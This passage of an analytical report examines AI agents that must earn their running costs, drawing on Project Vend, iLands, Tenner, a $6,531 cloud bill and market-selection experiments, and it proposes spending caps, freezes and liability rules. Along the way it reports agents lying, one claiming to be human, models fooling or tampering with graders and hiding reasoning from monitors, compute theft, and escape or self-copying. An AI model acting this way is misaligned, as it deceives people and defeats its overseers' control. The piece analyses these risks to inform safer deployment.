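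Andon Labs could test whether the threat of ruin or the profit goal leads agents to lie and break agreements. It could run the same models with and without operating costs, and with instructions either to maximise profit or just to keep the business solvent. It could also sort the existing lies and broken agreements by the agent's balance at the time. They should cluster at low balances if the threat of ruin drives them, and continue after the agent is rich if the profit goal does.

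## Agents that try to pay their own way with real money

The money in Vending-Bench is simulated, but since at least 2024 companies and hobbyists have also given language-model agents real money to manage, through cryptocurrency wallets and later through payment cards and shops. Some of these agents are supposed to earn enough to cover their own running costs.

### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what such an agent would have to earn. Over a period such as a week, it funds itself if

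expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Model use is the price of the tokens the agent processes. Cloud covers rented computers and storage, and retries are the tokens and tool calls the agent uses on failed attempts.

An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually run out of money, a result known as gambler's ruin. It needs a surplus as well as a reserve to carry it through bad weeks.

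Qu and colleagues describe four levels of self-sufficiency:

- At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the money, and can stop the agent by switching it off.
- At Level 2, the agent holds its own money, buys its own services and breaks even. Its hosting company can still shut it down, whatever its balance.
- At Level 3, the agent can also keep going through copies elsewhere if one is shut down.
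- At Level 4, it can also change its strategies, tools and code when prices or rules change.

They accept that no agent has reached Level 4 and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. In one 2025 test they cite, the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects, though current models are much stronger. They also cite a developer's report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post.

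### A month's accounts

Jay reports in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that in August 2026 an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents have to earn the credits they run on, quoted a software developer $20 per research brief. Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about $1 an hour for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model. A small server rents for $5 to $10 a month, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*.

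The other figures below are assumptions: $30 a month for search and data tools, an extra 10% on model and tool costs for retries, and a $1 payment fee per sale.

| Monthly cost | Runs all day | Runs two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $720 | $60 |
| Tools | $30 | $30 |
| Server | $10 | $10 |
| Retries | $75 | $9 |
| Total before payment fees | $835 | $109 |
| Briefs it must sell | 44 | 6 |

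An agent that runs all day has to sell about 45 briefs a month. One that runs for two hours a day has to sell six, and has ten hours of model time for each. An agent close to breaking even can save money most easily by not running between jobs.

Finding customers is harder. If one email in a hundred leads to a sale, the first agent must send 4,400 emails a month and the second must send 600. An extra email adds very little to either agent's costs, so an agent that is short of money has good reason to send more.

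### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. In its prompt, they told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0 (Willison, *Project Vend*).

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money and that employees goaded it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. At one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for an office vending business because the agent had made too many mistakes.

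The warning about bankruptcy evidently did not make Claudius guard its cash. The Decoder reports that agents without strict guidelines often act too friendly and lack business sense. One might expect a model trained to be a helpful assistant to sell at a loss to please a customer, but an agent with a strong survival drive would do the opposite.

Results improved in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Anthropic upgraded the shopkeeper to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave it software to track customers, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Because the models and tools changed together, it is unclear from the profits which caused the improvement.

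The shops took in little money. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's post, lists one day's revenue as $408.75 and one running total as $2,649.20, against a quarterly target of $15,000. The shops still had to pay for stock out of those sales.

A shop with a positive margin may still not meet Qu and colleagues' condition, because it would also have to pay for the model's tokens and, to run without a subsidy, for the time people spend keeping it going. Anthropic concluded that such agents still need considerable human support. In San Francisco, Anthropic also provided the premises and a building full of potential customers.

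### iLands agents that emailed strangers

On iLands, a platform the start-up PawLogic launched in late July 2026, agents are meant to pay for themselves from their income. Reasoning, sending messages and using tools reduce an agent's balance, and an agent with nothing left goes dormant. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), a dormant agent keeps its memory and possessions and wakes when someone tops up its balance.

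By September, iLands agents were emailing journalists, bloggers and researchers to ask for paid work. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child, wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and called looking for work "a survival mechanic". Another agent offered to "walk" through real places on Street View and describe them. It had made no sales in 18 days, according to its email in *Dan, stop encouraging it* (Things That Caught My Attention, 2026).

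At least one agent has found a paying customer. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes paying an agent called Sarah Kelly $5 for an article about what it costs to be an agent, then $3 more for extra detail. According to the agent's article, 1,000 credits are worth about $1. A short reply uses about 10 credits, an image 50 to 150, and ten seconds of video up to 1,000. A full day uses between a few hundred and a few thousand credits, or very roughly $0.30 to $3.

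If all $8 reached the agent, the money would cover eight days at 1,000 credits a day. An agent that used credits at the same rate and sold nothing for 26 days would need $26 from other sources. Sarah's article lists two, gifts and jobs on the platform. But gifts and payments between agents only move credits among them. For the agents as a group to pay their own way, enough money must come from people who want their work.

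PawLogic also sets the price of a credit, so an agent may balance its account without covering the cost of its computing. The company plans to train future models on records of the agents' behaviour, which could make it worthwhile to run the agents at a loss.

Publicity can also be expensive for an agent that pays for every reply. Bronsdon first wrote to an agent called Pip after a philosopher's post about Pip drew more than a million views. Pip never answered, and Bronsdon suspects that it had received so many messages that it ran out of credits.

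The agents that contacted Jay and Futurism disclosed that they were AI. This made the messages more honest, but Jay points out that people still had to spend time reading them. For example, if an agent makes one $20 sale per hundred emails and each email takes a minute to read, the recipients together spend 100 uncompensated minutes reading for each sale.

It is less clear whether the threat of running out of money made the agents beg. The platform gives agents a balance and expects them to earn, so looking for work is not emergent behavior. Pleading poverty might be, but people often write such pleas, and the agents may have imitated them. "Survival" also overstates the stakes for an agent that can be restarted with its memory intact.

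A reader's comment on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier describes a similar case with a harsher threat. In an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry, an agent selling novelty mugs was told it would be shut down if it didn't make a sale, and it emailed about 200 people and organisations. The experiment had no second agent working without the threat, so it doesn't show whether the threat increased the number of emails.

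### Mutual aid on the platform

PawLogic says that agents in its three-week trial also did things that nobody had scripted. Some formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled credits to rescue agents that were close to going dormant. When the company limited daily transfers, Sanctuary recorded IOUs and settled them later. One agent spent most of its earnings studying architecture, earned almost nothing from it and went dormant. Other agents then spent credits on virtual candles for it.

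The rescues resemble the donations in *The Energy Society*, but almost all of those donations came from agents whose prompt gave them a shared goal. PawLogic's announcement, which is an advertisement for the platform, doesn't include how often agents helped one another or let one another go dormant.

The architecture student chose drawing over income, an exception to the idea that agents with a budget will put survival first. The *TerraLingua* agents similarly neglected food when their prompt urged them to be creative. If the platform or a user had given the architecture student an artistic character, its choice would be unsurprising.

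### A business with $100 and 60 days

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a simpler experiment. An AI operator called Tally was given $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 without using spam or fake reviews or pretending to be human. A person opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. Tally chose what to sell and ran in scheduled sessions a few times a day, with text files as its only memory between sessions.

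Tally chose to sell a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. It would need 257 sales to reach its target, or more than four a day. The site had 24 visitors on its second day, so about one in six would have had to buy the guide, but none did. Tally also found another AI business selling similar kits, which still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

Two days without a sale are normal for a new business and are weak evidence of how it will do. After several sessions of planning, writing and answering posts, Tally had spent none of its $100, so its owner was paying for the computing, or at least not charging it to the budget. Because the accounts leave out that cost, they would not show whether Tally had met Qu and colleagues' condition even if it earned $10,000.

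### Agents with wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent hold money without a bank account, because anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend from it. Sigil Wen's Automaton stops an agent when its wallet is empty. Qu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a wallet. They also describe Spore.fun, where agents with wallets compete in a shared environment.

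Most of these agents rely on a single source of income, usually meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies whose price depends mainly on online attention. One successful coin could pay for years of computing, so an agent can be rich without being able to do useful work. Its income can also disappear as soon as people lose interest or a platform changes its rules. Ruin theory implies that it should save much more from a windfall than an agent with steady customers.

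Qu and colleagues warn that an agent under pressure to earn may find that spam or fraud pays better than honest work. They expect safety training to reduce this risk but not remove it. The iLands emails are a mild example, since unwanted email mostly burdens people other than the sender.

### An agent with no budget to run down

In May 2026, an agent ran up a cloud-computing bill of $6,531.30 in about a day. Its operator had asked it to scan DN42, a computer network run by hobbyists. According to Cross, a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

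The agent planned to use five large machines, each with 48 processors, so that the scan would be fast and have backup capacity. Most of the bill built up because, whenever the set-up failed, the agent created another set of machines without recognising that the earlier ones were still running. The operator had set no spending limit. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the DN42 community for donations.

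Retries add less than a tenth to the total in the monthly accounts above, but here they were the largest expense. Unlike agents that have a budget, this agent had no funds of its own to run out of, and its task was to complete a scan, so overspending did not get in the way of its goal. Nothing in this case suggests that a capable model will save money merely because the money is valuable to someone else.

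The agent stopped when its operator shut it down. Cross describes it as resisting shutdown because it kept running while members of the network tried to distract it and waste its computing, but that is misleading because the people it ignored were strangers with no control over it.

Even a warning based on the bill could have arrived after nearly all the money was gone. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that cloud billing lags roughly a day behind such spending. If the agent spent evenly over the day, it passed $100 after about 22 minutes. A rule that stopped the agent from renting large machines would have worked immediately, and InfoQ (2026) reports that such controls already existed.

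In another case, agents stuck in a loop ran up $47,000 in fees for online services, according to Mavrou in *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*.

### Payment and identity

An agent without an operator has no operator's bank card or cloud account to use, so it must find another way to pay for computing. TechCrunch reported in December 2026 that this remains a surprisingly ordinary obstacle for rogue agents, according to Сизов's Ukrainian translation, *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (2026).

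The article describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute designed in 2024 to see whether agents could sustain themselves outside a laboratory. Paying for computing was among the hardest parts. An agent needs a means of payment to rent a server, and getting one usually requires passing an identity check. The models of the time could not produce convincing documents. Newer models may do better, and some already have access to their users' bank accounts. Researchers quoted in the article therefore expect the need for money and identity checks to delay the problem rather than solve it.

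An agent might also steal computing power. The article reports that the AI company Perplexity fended off an autonomous AI hacker that spent two weeks trying to run leading models at Perplexity's expense. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the risk may be greater inside AI companies, where computing power and the credentials to use it are close at hand. An agent that stole computing power would not need to earn anything, so Qu and colleagues' condition would not limit it.

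A small experiment suggests that honest agents meet other obstacles first. In September 2026, Schneier published an email from an agent called Tenner in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Tenner had a server, a metered model budget, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents or deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asked.

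Tenner reported that in 20 hours it never got far enough to face an identity check. Some websites blocked it with puzzles meant to exclude bots, and some rejected it because its internet address belonged to a data centre. Others restricted new accounts. Payment services and freelance sites took about two days to pay out, longer than the experiment lasted. A market for AI agents let it join without an identity check, but the only task that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27, nearly three times what Tenner had.

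The two accounts are compatible. Tenner's deadline ruled out services that pay slowly. An agent with a month to earn money could wait for them, but would then be more likely to face an identity check. Tenner also reported that websites treated it no better when it admitted to being a bot. If that is true, agents that need money have a reason to hide that they are bots.

One reader doubted that the agents emailing Schneier were autonomous. Schneier replied that a person might be behind the emails, although they read like AI writing. Tenner's list of obstacles is plausible whether or not a person was behind the email, but the doubt makes the email weaker evidence of what an agent does without help.

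### Publicity and missing failures

Much of the income in these cases depends on the novelty of an AI trying to earn a living. Bronsdon bought an article about being an agent and published it in his newsletter. Tally's product was a guide to the system that ran Tally, and the iLands agent selling virtual walks used its own lack of sales as a reason to write about it. A journalist may pay $8 for the first such story but probably not for the hundredth. Repeat orders from customers who don't care whether an AI did the work would be much better evidence that agents can support themselves.

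Human help is also easy to overlook. *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, by Danjou, describes an agent called Elif that sold code-review software. Elif admitted that it had no customers a week after launch and that it had a human operator. It could keep looking for customers only because its survival did not yet depend on finding any. An agent can outlast a better one if its operator supports it for longer.

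Failed projects are probably underrepresented because many stop without reporting it. Tally noted in its log that a dead session cannot report that it is dead. Even the agents that email journalists about having no sales are still running. Some profitable agents may also go unreported, since an operator with a reliable source of income has good reason not to tell competitors. The public cases therefore cannot show what share of agents break even, only that few have published accounts in which income from customers covers every cost.

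## Proposals for deploying agents that must cover their costs

Few agents have shown that they can cover their costs, so anyone who deploys one has to plan for it running out of money. They must also decide what to tell the agent about its account, whether to copy the agents that earn the most, and who can stop an agent from spending.

### When the balance reaches zero

An agent that must cover its costs may run out of money halfway through a job that a customer has already paid for. The owner could keep the service running by always topping up the account, but then the agent would have no real budget. A deployer can instead make the agent stop taking orders when it has only enough money left to finish the work it has already accepted. For example, an agent that spends $2 a day and has ten days of work outstanding should take no new orders once it is down to $20.

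The choice is harder when an agent can pay for copies of itself. Qu and colleagues describe several ways to divide the money:

- Each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns. The developer gets nothing and cannot stop a copy by withdrawing its funds.
- All the copies share one wallet with the developer, who can stop them by emptying it.
- Each copy has a private wallet but pays the developer part of any surplus above a set level.

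They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. Agents that share a wallet also share losses, so one agent stuck in a loop, like the one that ran up a $6,531 cloud bill, could empty the wallet and stop all the others.

Pasichnyk, whose only game with mating had no attacks, suggests a softer selection pressure, in which every agent survives but only some reproduce. A deployer could do the equivalent by keeping every agent running but copying only some, and would still have to decide how to choose which ones to copy.

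### What to tell the agent

An agent that can see its balance can ration its spending and warn its owner before the money runs out. But it can also misread the balance, as the vending agents did when they panicked with hundreds of dollars left. One compromise is to show the agent only the budget for its current task and have the program around it enforce the overall limit. The program must then also warn the owner if the whole business is failing, because the agent can't see the overall balance.

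Qu and colleagues treat long-term survival as a typical goal for a self-funded agent in order to analyse the risks, not to recommend it. There is some reason to leave survival out of the instructions, because the models that Lu and colleagues threatened with dismissal often invented profits, though perhaps only to please the board. A neutral prompt could say that the service pauses when the account is empty and that the owner will decide whether to restart it. This gives the agent the same financial facts without casting it as a character trying to survive. The benefit may vary by model, because not every model became less violent when told it was in a game.

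### Would dependence make agents behave well?

Masumori and Ikegami think survival pressure could make agents safer, an idea they call ecological alignment. If an agent lives on what society gives it, cooperating helps it survive, because agents that share society's values "gain access to resources, support, and long-term viability". They argue that such an agent would adapt as society's demands changed, whereas developers have to keep revising training and fixed rules.

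Their own experiment does not test this argument, because nobody on the grid rewarded agents for behaving well.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine the argument with a mathematical model. An aligned agent gives up a fraction c of its resources to help people, while a self-directed agent spends everything on making more copies. People reward an aligned agent with probability s and mistakenly reward a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The reward is B times what an agent normally earns. Helping people pays for itself in normal times if

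(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If helping uses 10% of an agent's resources and the reward is 20% of its normal earnings, s must be at least 75%. If the reward is 10% of its normal earnings, s must be 100%, which means people must never make a mistake.

An agent gains no advantage over its rivals from benefits that everyone shares. If its work makes a whole town richer, every agent there gains customers, including those that did nothing to help and had none of the expense.

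When rewards are too small to favour helping on their own, agents' dependence on people can still favour some of it. Agents that share software and servers can all fail at once, and if people restore the helpful ones first, helping works like insurance. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, such a failure has a 2% chance of happening each generation. If helping uses 10% of an agent's resources and people offer no other reward, selection favours helping at most 20% of the time under their formula. If people choose correctly only 90% of the time, the limit falls to about 8%. If the agents can also restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, it falls to zero.

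Self-funding may weaken the premise of ecological alignment. An agent with savings and backup servers needs less help after a failure, so it has less reason to earn it.

Another difficulty is that an agent's income comes from its customers, so it may not reflect the agent's effect on everyone else. Most people who received unwanted emails from iLands agents were not customers and had no payments to withhold. Even customers can punish only the harm they notice. Suppose a false advertisement earns an agent $10 and people catch one in twenty. The penalty must be more than $200 to make lying unprofitable on average. An agent with only $50 cannot pay that, so increasing the fine would not deter it. Fines are least effective against agents that are nearly broke, which may also have the most reason to cheat.

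The argument also fails if the agent can influence whoever judges it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which models penalised for visible misbehaviour in their reasoning learned to hide it, and a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In Lo and Zhao's model, very strong penalties combined with imperfect checks can favour evasion over good behaviour. Avida's organisms behaved differently when tested, though they had no intention to deceive.

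A defender of ecological alignment can reply that training has the same weakness, because it also rewards whatever the grader sees. A market at least has many judges, which could include other agents, and many judges are harder to fool than one. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) asks whether a population can stay aligned if its members enforce norms on one another, even as individual agents drift, and reports partial support from a simplified model. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that giving each system the right objective does not determine what happens when many capable systems share a world.

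This reply justifies using ecological pressure alongside training, but not instead of it. Customers can discipline an agent that sells them bad work, but someone has to write and enforce rules to make it pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. Such rules are the kind of top-down control that Masumori and Ikegami hoped to go beyond.

### Selection without a wish to survive

A deployer who removes every mention of survival from the prompt may still create selection by reinvesting earnings. Suppose 1% of the money in a group of agents belongs to agents that cut corners, and their funds grow 5% faster per round than everyone else's. After n rounds,

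corner-cutters' funds ÷ other agents' funds = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

Corner-cutters hold half the money when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which takes about 94 rounds, or under two years if a round is a week. The early rounds could look reassuring, because their share is still only about 10% after 50 rounds, but it reaches 94% after 150.

Here, "5% faster" means that in each round, a corner-cutter's dollar grows to 1.05 times what another agent's dollar grows to. If the others' funds grow by 2% in a round, the corner-cutters' funds grow by 7.1%. The calculation also assumes that every agent reinvests all its earnings, copies behave like the originals, and the advantage never changes.

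Breaking any of these assumptions can change the result. If the deployer withdraws all profits after each round and gives every agent the same budget, the advantage does not compound. The advantage may also shrink as customers learn to distrust the agents, and a lone corner-cutter may go broke before it can multiply. Confiscating 5% of corner-cutters' funds each round would be just enough to stop their rise, since 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly below 1. But if the deployer also mistakenly took 2% of the other agents' funds each round, corner-cutters would still reach half in about 260 rounds.

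In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) observed selection of this kind in language models. In each run, 20 agents controlled by Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, every token an agent generated used up 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers gave its replacement a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors.

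Over ten runs, average token use in this market fell from 309 to 160 per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In another market, where tokens were free but each wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%. Accuracy also rose, to 67%, in a control group that had no money and where the researchers removed agents at random, though that increase could be due to chance. Rewording prompts therefore does not by itself explain the fall to 10%.

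None of the agents knew the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no memory or feedback, so they could not have been trying to survive. Selection had favoured prompts that went bankrupt more slowly, but the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units per round at the end.

The market was unrealistic because it paid for wrong answers, which a customer who checked the sums would refuse to buy. But many customers cannot easily check the work they buy. Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as evidence in a dispute between Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who warned in 2026 about AI that can evolve, and Maarten Boudry, who replied that such AI is "domesticated, not feral". Boudry's comparison with domestication suggests that as long as people choose which agents to copy, they can choose by audited quality instead of profit.

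*From Firms to Computation* (2025) points out that companies can copy a successful AI system immediately and measure its performance more precisely than a person's. This precision helps only if companies measure what matters. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that competition within a population can reward agents for spending less on safety checks, and that standard tests of individual agents cannot detect this.

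A deployer could also limit the number of copies of an agent, even if each had passed its tests, solely because of how a population of agents can grow. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that acquire resources and deploy more agents. If collaborating makes them better at this, their growth can start to reinforce itself once the population passes a threshold.

### Caps, freezes and wallets

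In the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026, revised August), Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, many of whom belong to the cryptocurrency research group IC3, warn about "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone could release such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary service agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. In tests the survey cites, models copied themselves on the same machine but could not complete the whole process on outside servers, partly because of identity checks.

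Allen and colleagues also argue that a wallet does not make an agent independent. It lets the agent pay without asking for approval each time, but the operator can still switch off the server. Software can also make automated payments through ordinary financial services, without cryptocurrency. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports on another IC3 study, which covered more than 1,900 projects and found no clear evidence on most platforms that agents were trading autonomously.

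The survey proposes spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent when its spending suddenly rises. These controls matter more with cryptocurrency because nobody can reverse a completed payment. But a cap on each wallet would be easy to evade, since anyone can open another wallet without registering. A cap on the total that an owner's agents spend would work better.

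Agents using the new automated payment systems mostly pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to the dollar. Two large issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze the coins they issue and have done so to enforce sanctions. An agent that keeps its savings in stablecoins is therefore easier to stop than one that holds a currency without an issuer.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose controlling the whole market in which agents trade. They call a set of linked markets for AI agents a sandbox economy, which is permeable if events inside it can easily affect the human economy. They expect a large, highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

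One proposal is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. This could contain a sudden collapse like the "flash crash" of 2010, which experts generally blame on automated trading. It could also stop agents from turning large paper profits directly into more computing power. But a completely sealed economy would be useless, and no single company can decide how open the market is.

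Tomašev and colleagues suggest making the market fairer by giving every user's agent the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources. They acknowledge that a more capable agent might still bid better. They also suggest digital credentials that regulators could revoke if an agent broke the rules.

Tomašev and colleagues propose AI monitors that watch transactions and flag suspicious ones. An automated system could then freeze the money temporarily, and human experts would decide the most difficult cases. Agents might still learn to fool the monitors, and a mistaken freeze could bankrupt an honest agent with a small reserve. They recommend small supervised trials first, such as managing a university's energy grid.

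Qu and colleagues also propose watching for unusual purchases of computing power and making fully automated participation harder, for example with puzzles that exclude bots. Such barriers already obstruct honest agents like Tenner, but an agent willing to use false documents might get past them.

### Who is liable?

Courts currently look for a person or company behind the software to hold liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues consider giving self-funded agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them, seize their funds and require them to carry insurance or post a bond. A bond would help with the agent that has only $50, because the money for a larger penalty would already be set aside.

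People might use an agent with little money to avoid paying for harm they caused, so Qu and colleagues would keep anyone who helps deploy the agent or profits from it partly liable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of coordinated agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. Nobody would then have to find the one agent at fault, but the group would still need money to pay for the harm.

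Financial rules leave a similar gap. Allen and colleagues (2026) rely on guidance that the US financial crime agency FinCEN issued in 2013 and 2019. The 2013 guidance treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who simply use it. Regulators therefore mainly supervise the points where people convert cryptocurrency to or from ordinary money, which agents that pay one another directly may rarely reach.

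The 2019 guidance extended the rules to services that disguise the source of payments. US prosecutors relied on it in a case over one such service, Tornado Cash. They based their argument on the work of keeping the service running rather than on who first wrote the code. By that reasoning, a person who maintains an agent could be its operator, but it is unclear who the law would apply to if a developer launched an agent and then stopped maintaining it. In The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), an industry figure named Kirkley asks how, in practice, anyone would recover money that an agent should not have spent.

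### The case for self-funding

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) quotes the view that agents' inability to hold and spend money is a "huge limiting factor". An agent that pays its own bills has a reason to avoid waste, unlike the agent that rented large machines for a small job. A spending limit would give an agent much of the same incentive without requiring it to earn anything. If the agent must earn income, its earnings are evidence that someone values the work enough to pay for it, although customers may pay for work they cannot judge.

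A self-funded agent could also keep serving its customers even if its operator lost interest or went out of business. Qu and colleagues add that agents now depend heavily on individual platforms, which can suspend accounts or change their rules. An agent that could move its work and money elsewhere would be more reliable, and more profitable for its developer.

The same independence makes a harmful agent harder to stop. A deployer could get most of the benefit by arranging a backup host and naming a second organisation to take over if the first fails. That organisation would need the money to keep the agent running and the authority to shut it down.
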